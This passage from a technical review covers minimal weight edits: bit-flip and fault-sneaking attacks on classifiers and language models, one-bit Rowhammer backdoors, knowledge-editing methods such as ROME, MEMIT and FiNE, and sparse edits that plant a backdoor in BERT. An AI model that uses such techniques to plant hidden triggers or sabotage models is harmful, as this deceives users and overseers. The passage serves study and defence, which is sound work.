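All four methods succeeded on at least 98.9% of the images. The gradient scheme had an easier task because it used no keep set. Fault sneaking and the search of Bai and colleagues had to protect the same auxiliary images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet, and left similar accuracy, but their counts of flipped bits on CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 33. One altered weight can account for several flipped bits, so an average of 5.6 flipped bits means that at most 5.6 weights changed on average.

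Even these lower counts have not been proven to be the smallest possible. Bai and colleagues search only the weights that lead to the original label or the target label, and they acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. BFAVerifier, by contrast, can prove for some digit classifiers that no change to a single parameter will change an image's label.

When Bai and colleagues doubled a network's width, the average number of bits they flipped rose from 5.6 to 8.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to 8.5 on ImageNet. Small edits may be rarer in the wider networks, or the search may just be worse at finding them, so defenders also have trouble comparing networks.

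### Accuracy and the size of the keep set

The keep set had a much clearer effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the full test sets after flipping either one image or 16. The first column below gives the total number of images in the search, including the targets.

| Images in search | MNIST, 1 target | MNIST, 16 targets | CIFAR-10, 1 target | CIFAR-10, 16 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
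| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

With 50 images and 16 targets, the keep set has only 34 images. The 50 images impose 450 inequalities on 2,010 parameters, so the search can alter the layer in ways that cannot be detected from those images. A thousand images impose 9,000 inequalities and represent the test set far better.

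Even in the best case, changing the classification of one MNIST image lowered test accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or about 80 images. That is roughly a fifth of the loss reported for the 2017 methods. A smaller loss should be possible, because the search minimised the size of the edit and considered only images in the keep set.

Damage also depends on how many labels the task has. In Bai and colleagues' tests, changing the predicted label of one image lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.09 points on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 labels and CIFAR-10 has ten, so editing the weights of two labels affects a much smaller share of ImageNet's images.

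### A ceiling of about ten flips

Zhao and colleagues flipped the classification of almost every target image when they had fewer than ten targets. With more targets, the number of flipped images stayed at around ten, so the success rate fell. They interpret this limit as the network's tolerance for hidden faults when only the last layer changes.

Some limit of this kind must exist for a large enough keep set. In the last layer, the gap between two logits is a linear function of the hidden values. If every kept image scores higher for label A than for label B, then any image whose hidden values are a weighted average of theirs does too. No edit to the last layer can therefore give that image label B while every kept image still scores higher for A.

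This argument gives no reason for the number ten in particular, though. Each label has 201 adjustable parameters in the last layer. If the hidden values of 100 images, with a constant 1 for the bias, are linearly independent, some edit can give those images any labels. A trained network's hidden values may vary in far fewer directions than that, which would lower the limit. A linear program with 2,010 unknowns could determine whether 16 flips were possible in each case. The penalised search cannot rule them out, and it had already missed much sparser edits in easier problems.

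Other experiments have changed the labels of many more images under different conditions. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 of the 88 million bits in an ImageNet classifier, which made it label every image of a hen "goose". Images of one class have similar hidden values, so the same change can relabel them all. The edited network's accuracy was 59.35%, about ten points below the usual score for classifiers of its type. Sotoudeh and Thakur also changed hundreds of answers when they repaired a network on 752 photographs, but they used a decoupled network and could choose among several of its layers.

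Theory also suggests that the limit depends on the network's spare capacity. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, 2021) shows that changing one unit's weights and bias can produce any desired output on a chosen input. With high probability, the edit leaves performance on a fixed validation set unchanged, even if whoever makes the edit has never seen that set. Tyukin attributes this to over-parameterisation, meaning the network has more parameters than its task requires. The figure of ten is therefore best read as a result for one search method, one layer and two small networks.

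### Two sign flips

An edit that must preserve other answers is much harder to find than one that only has to do damage. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) studied what happens when a few weights change sign. A computer stores a number's sign in one bit, so flipping that bit turns a weight w into −w. Each flip has an L0 count of 1 and an L1 cost of 2|w|.

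Two such flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, by 99.8% of its original value. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers. Network size had no clear relation to how much accuracy was lost. In a system that outlines objects in photographs, one flip left the outline of a dog almost intact but gave the dog the wrong label.

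Most weights are much less sensitive than this. In many of the networks, Galil and colleagues could flip up to 100,000 randomly chosen signs without a consistent loss of accuracy, so two selected flips can do far more damage than 100,000 random ones. *Bit Flip Attack Crushing Neural Network With Progressive Bit Search* (Rakin, 2019) had earlier reported the same contrast in ResNet-18. Flipping 13 selected bits out of 93 million lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%.

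The position of a weight explains part of the difference. In the image classifier ShuffleNetV2, one selected flip in the first ten layers cut accuracy by 93.9%, while one in the last ten layers cut it by 0.01%. Early layers detect edges and textures, and every later layer uses their output. Flipping a second sensitive weight in the same edge detector can partly cancel the first flip, so an edit with a higher L0 count can do less harm.

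These counts are also upper limits on the smallest number of flips needed, since another method may find a smaller set. Galil and colleagues compared methods on a version of ResNet-50 with eight-bit weights. One method needed 23 flips to cut accuracy by 75.4%, another needed five to cut it by 99.7%, and one of their own cut it by 99.4% with a single flip.

Because so few weights are this sensitive, protecting them can greatly reduce the damage from an attack. With about 1% of parameters protected, an earlier attack on ResNet-50 caused an accuracy loss of 1.3% instead of 93.9%. Galil and colleagues write that this level of protection nullified the attack on every model they tried, but they still report a loss of 44.3% for MobileNet-V2.

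### One stored bit

Several recent studies describe attacks that flip only one bit. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, found that flipping one bit in a full-precision model is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears when an input contains a particular trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports the same for quantized models. These counts are not directly comparable with the number of flips needed to change the classification of an unaltered image, because a backdoor attacker changes the input as well as the weights.

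Most of the counts in this literature are for an attacker who can flip only the intended bits. On real memory chips, other bits flip too. Fei (2026) explains in *ROBBIN* that these unintended flips lower both the success of a backdoor and the accuracy on normal inputs, by amounts that vary from chip to chip. When Fei took each chip's behaviour into account, backdoors in two small CIFAR-10 classifiers worked close to 90% of the time on three chips, with accuracy above 83%. A count from software therefore measures how sensitive the network is, and is only indirect evidence of how hard a physical attack would be.

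### From small classifiers to large models

*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit also reduced several large language models to near-zero accuracy. Galil and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, from 78% to 0% on a set of 50 mathematics problems by flipping the signs of two weights. The model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, but the two flips still damaged the whole answer.

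Random faults are also more dangerous in language models than the image experiments suggest. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random bit flips caused a catastrophic failure in 26 of 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, and flipping a single bit reproduced some of those failures. Galil and colleagues suggest that errors build up as a language model generates text because each new token depends on the earlier ones, whereas an image classifier gives its answer in one step.

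The effect of flipping a bit also depends on the type of bit. Language models usually store weights in a format where some of the bits, called the exponent, set the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight smaller than 1 can multiply it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Such an edit has an L0 count of 1 but an enormous L1 cost. One random exponent flip left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6% accuracy.

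Results still vary widely between models and search methods. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) used five methods to each select 64 bits in each of three language models, then flipped the bits one at a time. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, but none reduced Gemma-2-2B's by even a tenth. A different method found three bits that halved Gemma's accuracy. Galil and colleagues' basic sign-bit method, which was highly destructive in other tests that flipped two or more bits together, found only one bit across all three models that halved accuracy when flipped alone.

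Accuracy can also understate the damage. Of the 64 flips that one method selected in Llama-2-7B, 61 made the model extremely poor at predicting ordinary text, but only one halved its score on a multiple-choice test. The original score was 47.1%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that has lost all its knowledge can still keep more than half its score. Wang and colleagues also found that some flips made the model give the same answer to most questions while reducing its accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value.

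All these language-model experiments aimed to degrade the model or used random faults. None tried to change one chosen answer and preserve the rest, as the fault sneaking study did with images. A keep set of 1,000 images preserved accuracy on MNIST, but that result is a poor guide to how well a similar list of prompts would protect a language model. A thousand digits are a reasonable sample of a task with ten labels, whereas a language model accepts any text and can continue it in countless ways.

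## Sparse and low-rank edits in language models

Most methods for correcting facts in a language model are locate-then-edit methods. They pick a place where the network seems to retrieve the fact, work out what the network would have to compute there to give the new answer, and solve for a change to a weight matrix that produces that result. The edit has low rank, but it usually changes every weight in the matrix.

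### Locating the fact

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer adds to it information from earlier tokens, through attention, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which handles each token separately. The first of the MLP's two weight matrices produces a long list of activations, called the key k. Locate-then-edit methods change the second matrix, W, which multiplies k to give the MLP's output.

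In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, the first of these methods. To choose the layer and token, they ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

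The MLPs of the early and middle layers became the usual place to edit facts, but the choice of layer may not matter much. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the localisation step from ROME, and ROME's success rate on LLaMA-2-7B fell only from 98.7% to 96.8%.

### From target to weight change

The next step keeps all weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the hidden state at the chosen place until the model gives the new answer with high probability, for example "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. The search puts random text in front of the prompt so that the target state works in different contexts. For a single layer, the target is an output m, and the residual r = m − Wk is the change the edit has to make to the layer's output.

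Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived a formula that turns the residuals of many facts into one weight change. Their method is called MEMIT. For u new facts, the formula uses these quantities:

- K₁ is a matrix whose columns are the keys of the u facts.
- M₁ is a matrix whose columns are the target outputs.
- R = M₁ − WK₁ is the matrix of residuals.
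- C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text.
- λ is a number that sets how strongly the edit should preserve old outputs, typically 15,000.

MEMIT assumes that W already gives the best least-squares fit to everything the layer stores. Under that assumption, a change Δ raises the squared error on the stored items by the sum of ‖Δk‖² over their keys. The best Δ therefore minimises

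> ‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ × (average of ‖Δk‖² over ordinary text)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and so

> Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The second term of the objective is a weighted squared L2 cost, which penalizes changes more heavily in directions that ordinary keys use often. If C₀ were the identity matrix, the term would be the plain squared L2 cost. C₀ takes the place of a keep set, but it limits only the average change in the layer's output and does not protect any particular answer.

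For a single fact, K₁ has one column, k, and the formula becomes

> Δ = r vᵀ, where v = (C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹ k

Row i of Δ is v multiplied by the i-th entry of r, so every row is a multiple of v and the edit has rank one. An edit for u facts has rank at most u, as with the exact L2 edits of Evans and Tanner.

A layer with two inputs and three outputs shows why the edit is usually dense. Let k = (1, 0), let C₀ have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let r = (5, 1, −10). Then v = (0.4, −0.2).

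| Entry of r | Row of Δ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2, −1 |
| 1 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| −10 | −4, 2 |

All six weights change, even though the second entry of the key is zero. With a plain L2 cost, the second column of the edit would be zero. Here the two inputs tend to be active together in ordinary text, so changing the second column offsets some of the damage from changing the first.

The edit also falls short of its target, changing the output by (2, 0.4, −4), which is 40% of r. In general, the fraction of r covered is s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. For keys from ordinary text, the average of s is the number of entries in the key divided by λ. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, has keys with 16,384 entries, so the average is about 1.09. An edit to one layer with that value of s would cover 52% of the distance. ROME requires the layer to reach its target exactly, which is the limit as λ goes to zero.

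MEMIT compensates by editing several layers in turn (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first edit makes a sixth of the required change, the second makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each edit because every change affects the layers above. *DOW-KE* (2026) points out that each of these solutions fits only its own layer's target and does not directly enforce the final one. It drops the target state and optimises the weights end to end.

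### What has replaced ROME and MEMIT

MEMIT greatly improved bulk editing. After it made 10,000 edits to GPT-J on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions. The model's accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

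MEMIT has the same weakness when edits arrive one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the growth of the edited weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper bound on the size of the weight matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits. Newer methods add the keys of past edits to C₀, so the bound grows only logarithmically. One of these methods, AlphaEdit, also confines Δ to directions that leave the outputs for stored keys unchanged.

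Liu and colleagues' own update keeps a running sum of kkᵀ and corrects the weights at each step so that, in a single layer, they match the result of making all the edits at once. The bound then stops growing. They used this version of MEMIT to make 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. The success rate was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The model gave the edited answer to rephrased prompts about half the time throughout.

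Liu and colleagues also tested making updates sparse by calculating the usual dense edit and then setting its smallest entries to zero. On Llama-3-8B this delayed the model's collapse, but the benefit lasted only a few hundred edits. Zeroing entries makes each update smaller but doesn't change how the updates accumulate.

Researchers have extended MEMIT's formula to other architectures. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) adapts it to models that split each MLP into many smaller networks, and makes edits up to six times faster than comparable methods.

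### Sparse Target Optimization

Most of this work improves the formula for Δ and takes the residual r as given. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, change r instead. Their method, Sparse Target Optimization or STO, adds an L1 penalty to the search for the target:

> (error on the new answer) + λ₂‖r‖₂² + λ₁‖r‖₁

The first two terms come from MEMIT. After the search, STO passes the target to MEMIT's formula unchanged, so the L1 penalty never acts on the weights directly.

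If an entry of r is zero, the matching row of Δ = r vᵀ is zero too. In the three-output example, setting the entry 1 in r to zero would also set the row (0.4, −0.2) to zero. Rows for nonzero entries stay dense because v is dense, so in GPT-J, a residual with only 100 nonzero entries out of 4,096 would still change 1.6 million weights.

The L1 norm of a one-fact edit is the L1 norm of r times the L1 norm of v. Since v does not depend on r, penalising r also lowers the L1 norm of the edit. But penalising r only selects which rows to change, whereas minimising the edit's L1 norm directly would also select columns.

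Chen and colleagues' main concern is interference between facts. Suppose two edits are Δₐ = rₐvₐᵀ and Δ_b = r_b v_bᵀ. Their overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each entry is a product of one number from r and one from v, so the sum splits into two factors:

> overlap = (rₐ · r_b) × (vₐ · v_b)

If the residuals are perpendicular, the overlap is zero for any keys. The squared L2 norm of two edits added together is the sum of their squared L2 norms plus twice the overlap. A large positive overlap therefore makes the combined change larger than it would be with no overlap, and a large negative overlap means that the edits partly cancel.

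For facts edited together, Chen and colleagues assume that C₀ is much larger than the contribution of the new keys. The estimate of s for GPT-J suggests that this may not hold in the direction of the key itself. However, the weaker condition kₐᵀC₀⁻¹k_b = 0 is enough to make the joint edit exactly the sum of the separate ones.

Penalising the overlap directly would require optimising thousands of residuals at once, which takes too much memory. STO instead makes each residual sparse and relies on sparse residuals sharing few entries. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of zero overlap is at least 1 minus the expected number of shared entries. This guarantee is weak because in a layer with 4,096 outputs, two residuals that each use 64 randomly chosen entries share one on average, which brings the bound down to zero. Sparse residuals can also cluster on the same entries.

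Across 500,000 pairs of facts in Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty reduced the mean absolute overlap between residuals, |rₐ · r_b|, from 541 to 251, while the mean error on the new answer rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. The penalty mostly shrank the small entries of the residuals, and the largest kept about 100.4% of their original size. The drop in overlap therefore did not come from shrinking every residual uniformly, which would have required a 32% reduction.

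Chen and colleagues then made 2,000 edits at once to Qwen2.5-7B with each method, on ZsRE and on MCF, a version of CounterFact. Accuracy in the table is how often the model wrote the new answer exactly. KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities moved on other inputs, and top-1 preservation is how often the most likely token stayed the same.

| | MCF, MEMIT | MCF, STO | ZsRE, MEMIT | ZsRE, STO |
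|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on edited prompts | 92.3% | 99.9% | 79.5% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy on rephrased prompts | 70.4% | 71.7% | 73.5% | 82.6% |
| KL divergence | 2.23 | 0.65 | 3.97 | 1.57 |
| Top-1 preservation | 41.9% | 70.0% | 36.0% | 63.8% |

STO does better on every line, most clearly on preservation, but it still changed the most likely token in 30% of cases on MCF. At 10,000 edits, STO's accuracy on the edited prompts was 59.0%, compared with 5.7% for MEMIT, but its top-1 preservation was only 19.7%. The penalty also helped other editors. When Chen and colleagues added it to AlphaEdit, accuracy on MCF rose from 91.6% to 99.7% and top-1 preservation from 38.2% to 71.1%.

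The result depends on λ₁, which Chen and colleagues chose by hand while watching the terms of the objective during optimisation. On MCF, tripling the chosen value raised top-1 preservation from 70.0% to 82.8% but lowered accuracy on rephrased prompts from 71.7% to 62.0%. On ZsRE, tripling it improved both measures. With GPT-J on ZsRE, STO lowered accuracy on the edited prompts from 96.6% to 89.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no results for models above 14 billion weights, but the largest model in their experiments has only about seven billion.

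STO is also less sparse than its name suggests. Soft thresholding would set entries of r to exactly zero, but a limited number of ordinary gradient descent steps usually leaves them small and nonzero. The matching rows of Δ are then small and nonzero too, so the edit still changes nearly every weight in the matrix. STO shows that concentrating an edit on fewer outputs reduces side effects, even when the L0 count does not fall.

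### Editing about twenty neurons

Minimising the L1 cost of the weight changes would give a quite different edit. Suppose the only requirement is that a layer's output change by exactly r for one key. Each output then has its own linear constraint, and changing only the weight that multiplies the key's largest entry meets it at the lowest L1 cost. That entry is the same for every output, so the whole edit falls in one column of W, which holds the outgoing weights of one MLP neuron. In GPT-J, the edit would change at most 4,096 of the matrix's 67 million weights. It would also affect every prompt that activates the neuron, which is the harm C₀ is meant to limit.

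FiNE, the method of Pan and colleagues, edits a few such columns. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt by the direct effect of its outgoing weights on the logit of the old answer. For each token of the old answer, FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons from all layers except the last few. It then uses gradient descent to change those neurons' outgoing weights so that the model gives the new answer. One penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions within the prompt, and another discourages endless repetition of the new answer.

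FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact. In LLaMA-2-7B this comes to about 97,000 changed weights, compared with 45 million for ROME and 230 million for MEMIT. Pan and colleagues tested the methods on a set of counterfactual edits from WikiData:

| LLaMA-2-7B | ROME | MEMIT | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Gives it when the prompt uses another name for the subject | 72.2% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
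| Keeps other facts about the subject | 49.1% | 45.0% | 92.6% |

The largest difference is in the last row. In one example, Pan and colleagues edited the model to give the actress Jean Smart's occupation as cello teacher. After ROME's edit, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, while after FiNE's edit it still gave Seattle. However, FiNE produced somewhat more repetitive text than ROME or MEMIT.

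Pan and colleagues also replaced the selected neurons with random ones. On LLaMA-3-8B the edits still worked every time, and the model kept 84.1% of the other facts about the subject, compared with 90.5% for the selected neurons and 41.9% for ROME. Most of FiNE's advantage in locality therefore seems to come from changing few neurons and how it trains them, and less from finding the right ones. Selection mattered more for generalisation, where using random neurons reduced accuracy from 89.6% to 79.0% when the prompt used another name for the subject.

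If a random set of neurons of the same size works, the chosen set is probably not the only small set that does. The number 20 is also a setting rather than a measured requirement. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of neurons per answer token from 1 to 20, larger sets generally improved performance on reworded and related questions but slightly weakened locality.

### Sparse features outside the model

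A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so even an edit to one neuron can affect other facts. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead works on the units of a transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP. The transcoder has many more units, called features, than the MLP, but an L1 penalty during training keeps all but a few of them inactive at a time.

To select features, SCAN estimates how strongly each active feature directly influences each later one by multiplying the feature's activation by a gradient. If A is the matrix of these direct influences, summing over all paths gives A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. For each feature and for the old answer, SCAN keeps just enough of the strongest contributors for their combined share to reach a threshold. Of these, it edits only the features active on the subject's last token, because the others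 often stand for general ideas such as "a language".

Each feature has an output vector, and gradient descent changes the vectors of the selected features until the model gives the new answer. When the model runs on a prompt, SCAN adds the difference between the old and new vectors to the hidden state only if the prompt's active features sufficiently match those stored for an edit. The model's own weights don't change. The size of the edit is the number of selected features times the length of a hidden state, so it depends on the threshold for selecting features.

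After 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, SCAN scored 100% on the edited prompts, 98.3% on rephrasings and 93.0% on locality. AlphaEdit scored 91.9%, 25.9% and 74.5% on the same three measures. MEMIT scored only 9.3% on the edited prompts, but the version in the comparison did not account for earlier edits. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had a success rate of 98.8% after 1,000 edits on the same model and dataset. With SCAN, scores on general benchmarks held up through 3,000 edits.

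Sparsity is only one possible reason for these results. SCAN first checks whether an edit applies, so the model stays unchanged for most other prompts. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) gets high locality from a similar check without sparse features. A second network recognises queries about edited facts, and a third generates the weights of one extra neuron for each such query. An ordinary weight edit has no such check and acts on every input that reaches the changed weights.

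### Rescaling weights to change a behaviour

Sparse edits can also target a general behaviour instead of a fact. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from giving false answers when a prompt orders them to. They wrote pairs of prompts about 25 questions, one asking for a false answer and the other for a true one, and measured how active each input to each weight matrix was under both.

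An input gets a positive score if it is more than about 2.7 times as active when the model is ordered to lie. A weight's score is its absolute value times the score of its input. The method multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix by the same number, which can shrink them, set them to zero or reverse their signs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4% is roughly 280 million weights. Selecting the weights requires no gradients, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose the multiplier and prompt wording by testing candidates on separate validation questions.

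Averaged over five models, the honesty edit raised the share of honest answers to prompts that ordered a lie from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average and made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as in fiction. A separate edit to counter orders to write sexist text lowered the share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%.

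The 4% budget was much larger than necessary. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had inputs with positive scores, and the rest of the budget went to weights that were mostly close to zero. Editing only the positive-score weights gave the same 85.0% honesty on the first benchmark as the full edit, while editing only the others gave 65.1%, close to the unedited models' score. Even the smaller set is probably not minimal, since in three of the models, editing only about the first half of the layers achieved 95% of the gain.

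The set is not unique either. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built the edit from two separate groups of 25 prompts, the two versions shared only 49% to 58% of their positive-score weights.

### Budgets and minimums

| Method | What it restricts | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rank of the edit | 45 million per fact in LLaMA-2-7B |
| MEMIT | Rank of the edit | 230 million in LLaMA-2-7B |
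| STO | L1 size of the residual | Nearly all weights in the matrices MEMIT edits |
| FiNE | Number of neurons | 97,000 per fact in LLaMA-2-7B |
| SCAN | Number of transcoder features | None of the model's own |
| Training-free editing | Share of each matrix | About 280 million per behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B |

ROME and MEMIT find a true minimum, but of a weighted L2 cost and only for a target that gradient descent has already chosen. A different target that gives the same answer could have a smaller minimum. The methods that restrict which weights change are not claimed to find a minimum. Each ranks the candidates by a score, selects as many as its budget or threshold allows, and checks that the edit works. This gives an upper limit on the number of weights needed, as the tampering experiments on image classifiers did.

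These upper limits can be far above the true minimum. If a language model's output layer has its own weights, changing one of them is enough to make the model choose a given next token on one prompt, as in an image classifier. The L0 minimum for one prompt without a keep set is therefore 1, compared with FiNE's 97,000, but such an edit would also raise that token's logit in many unrelated contexts.

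The extra weights help the model give the new answer when the prompt is rephrased and keep its other answers unchanged. The number needed depends on which answers the edit must preserve, so the smallest edit is not well defined until those answers are specified. None of these methods lists them. ROME and MEMIT instead use an average over ordinary text, FiNE uses a penalty on its predictions within the edited prompt, and the training-free method uses limits on overall performance.

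## What a small edit does to other inputs

The harm an edit does to other inputs depends mainly on how the network uses the changed weights when it processes those inputs, which neither the L1 cost nor the L0 count measures. Researchers who minimise the size of an edit often hope to minimise its side effects too, and Refaeli and Katz left out the keep set for this reason.

### How an edit reaches other inputs

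Let g(x) be the gradient of the margin on an input x. To first order, an edit δ changes that margin by

> g₁(x)δ₁ + g₂(x)δ₂ + … + gₙ(x)δₙ

This sum is the inner product of g(x) and δ. In earlier layers, it has the same limits as the formula for the target input.

The change is at most the L1 cost times the largest |gᵢ(x)|, so a low L1 cost does put a limit on the harm. But suppose an edit removes a margin of γ on the target by changing only weight j. The margin on x then changes by

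> −γ × gⱼ(x) ÷ gⱼ(target)

The size of the edit has dropped out. The side effect depends on how strongly x uses the weight compared with the target.

Suppose the target input's margin is 5 and we can reduce it to zero by lowering the output weight of either of two hidden units. Unit A has the value 5 on the target and is active on 9,000 of 10,000 other inputs. Unit B has the value 4 and is active on 50 of them. The edit with the lowest L1 cost lowers unit A's output weight by 1, which changes a logit on 9,000 other inputs. Lowering unit B's output weight by 1.25 has a 25% higher L1 cost but changes a logit on only 50.

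A denser edit can also do less harm, because the effects of its individual weight changes on other inputs can cancel out. In the next example, three weights can be edited and the target's margin is again 5. The last three columns give the change in each margin.

| Input | Gradient | One weight: (−1, 0, 0) | Smallest L2: (−0.83, −0.17, −0.33) | Cancelling: (−2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5, 1, 2 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
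| Other input A | 4, 2, 2 | −4 | −4.33 | 0 |
| Other input B | 3, 1, 2 | −3 | −3.33 | 0 |
| Other input C | 6, 5, 1 | −6 | −6.17 | 0 |

The cancelling edit has 7.5 times the L1 cost of the one-weight edit, but it has no effect on the other inputs. It works because the first entry of each other input's gradient equals the sum of the other two entries, which isn't true of the target's gradient. The smallest L2 edit also changes all three weights, yet it does slightly more harm than the one-weight edit, so density alone doesn't help.

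An editor has to know how ordinary inputs use the weights to find such cancellations. MEMIT gets this information for one layer from C₀, a record of which entries of the key tend to be active together.

Some weights in language models affect the output for almost every input. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), multiplying one normalisation weight by four made LLaMA2-13B produce nonsense, while altering the weights at two other positions had no noticeable effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few such weights to zero raised OLMo-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen for their magnitude had no measurable effect.

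### Does changing fewer weights help?

*Neural Network Surgery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) points out that overall accuracy can hide an edit's side effects, because new errors and accidental corrections offset each other. The paper therefore scores every test input before and after an edit and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores, which it calls consistency. A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

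One test used a BERT model trained to judge film reviews. Planting a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning changed all 110 million weights and lowered accuracy only from 93.59% to 93.26%, but consistency was 0.697. These figures imply that the model's judgments went from right to wrong on about 2.0% of the reviews and from wrong to right on 1.7%. Editing 1,000 weights planted the backdoor equally well with a consistency of 0.941, which implies that only about 0.4% went from right to wrong.

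Their theoretical argument concerns a perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose it has d weights and an editor may change any m of them, where m is less than about 37% of d. Zhang and colleagues prove that

> m ≤ VC dimension ≤ 2(m + 1) × log₂(e × d ÷ (m + 1))

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the allowed edits can produce every possible combination of yes and no. With a million weights, it lies between 10 and 394 if ten weights may change, and is a million if all of them may change.

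The upper limit comes from counting the ways the edited unit can label a set of inputs. Once the editor has chosen which m weights to change, the unit behaves like a perceptron with m + 1 inputs, where the extra input is the unit's original total. A perceptron of that size can label the set in only a limited number of ways. Multiplying that number by the number of ways to choose m weights gives a limit for all the edits together.

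The theorem limits how many answers an editor can set independently, but a single edit can change many more answers than that. If one of the perceptron's inputs is always positive, raising that one weight far enough makes the answer yes every time. The theorem also does not account for the size of the changes or cover networks with hidden layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three families of methods:

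- **Lagrange methods** add an L1 penalty on the weight changes and apply soft thresholding after each training step.
- **Selecting methods** choose the weights in advance, at random or by a score such as the size of the gradient.
- **Dynamic methods** start by training every weight, then repeatedly reset the least important ones to their original values.

The table compares some of their backdoor experiments. SST-2 is another set of film reviews.

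| Network and data | Method | Weights changed | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 11 million | 92.7% | 98.6% | 0.572 |
| | L1 penalty | 488 | 92.3% | 94.6% | 0.715 |
| | Dynamic | 500 | 94.0% | 98.3% | 0.819 |
| | Dynamic | 3 | 91.5% | 95.5% | 0.683 |
| | Dynamic | 1 | 92.9% | 10.5% | 0.761 |
| BERT, SST-2 | Fine-tuning | 110 million | 90.1% | 100% | 0.511 |
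| | L1 penalty | 22 million | 92.1% | 92.3% | 0.984 |
| | Dynamic | 1,000 | 92.1% | 99.6% | 0.920 |

Restricting an edit to a few hundred or thousand weights clearly beat unrestricted fine-tuning, but changing fewer weights did not always give better results. On CIFAR-10, consistency was lower with three changed weights than with 500. On SST-2, the L1-penalised edit changed 22,000 times as many weights as the dynamic edit and had higher consistency, though it succeeded less often.

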